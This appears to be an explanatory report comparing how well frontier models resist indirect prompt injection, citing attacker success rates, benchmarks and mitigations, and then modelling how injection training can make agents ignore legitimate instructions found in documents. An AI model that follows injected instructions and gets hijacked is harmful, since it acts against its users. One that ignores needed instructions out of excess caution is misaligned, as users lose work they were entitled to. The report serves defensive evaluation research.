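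The table also suggests that OpenAI's training works best against OpenAI's own attacker. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell eighteenfold, while that of Gray Swan's attacks fell only about threefold. GPT-Red's attacks now look easier for Astra to resist than Gray Swan's. If each GPT-Red attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most about 3%, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%. Some of the difference arises because Gray Swan picked its attacks from a much larger collection, while GPT-Red's figure includes its failures. Even so, a developer who looked only at GPT-Red's figure would underestimate the risk from other attackers.

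Other models of the same generation are less robust than Astra. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests are comparable, its failure rate on indirect attacks is much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's. Agents are far more exposed to indirect attacks than chatbots are, because they read so much material from strangers.

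Google's models have also improved, from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. There is less evidence on the newer Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises its benchmark *FrontierBreach* as the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If this is right, the model is hard to attack but not immune. But the company has an interest in making its test look strong.

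Anthropic's models were the most robust family in the 2025 competition, and Anthropic also tests newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, for prompt injection. Results from companies' own tests are hard to compare because the companies use different attackers, and a model tends to look safer against the attacker it trained with. Anthropic has used Shade, which Gray Swan built, while OpenAI uses GPT-Red. A shared competition avoids this problem, especially if participants can adapt their attacks to every model.

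The chance that an agent in use will be hijacked depends not only on these success rates but also on how often it meets an attack and what it has permission to do. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside documents a day. They recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions, so that safety does not depend on the model's training alone.

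### Legitimate instructions in documents

An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions it finds in a document. A user may ask it to install a program by following the manual, or to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Training against injections could teach the agent to ignore these instructions too, which would be a form of over-refusal.

How likely this is depends partly on the mix of documents in training. Suppose an agent meets an instruction that it can't classify. With probability p the instruction is malicious, and otherwise the task requires it. The agent scores 1 for completing the task safely, 0 for leaving it unfinished and −L for carrying out a malicious instruction. Following the instruction then earns 1 − p − Lp on average, and ignoring it earns p, so following is better only when

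p < 1 / (2 + L)

If L is 8, the agent should follow the instruction only when the chance of an attack is below 10%. An agent trained on data in which half of such instructions are malicious would learn to ignore them all. If only one in a thousand is malicious once the agent is deployed, it will fail at many ordinary tasks to avoid a rare attack.

GPT-Red's training partly guards against the defender learning to ignore legitimate instructions. The defender must finish its original task to earn its reward, and OpenAI built most of the attack scenarios from ordinary tasks, some of which presumably depend on instructions in files. GPT-5.6 also trained on many tasks unrelated to attacks. But the reward penalises ignoring a legitimate instruction only in tasks that need one.

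OpenAI reports in its July post that it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and general ability and found normal capabilities unaffected. It concludes that the model did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests or using its tools less well. Neither OpenAI nor Wallace and colleagues give figures for these tests, so outsiders can't judge how small an effect the tests would have detected.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely. That result is about users' requests. An agent could accept every reasonable request and still skip a necessary step because it appeared in a file. A direct test would give agents pairs of similar documents, one with an instruction the user wants followed and one with an attack, and count how often they ignore the instruction and how often they follow the attack.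 XSTest and WildJailbreak already do something similar for chatbots.
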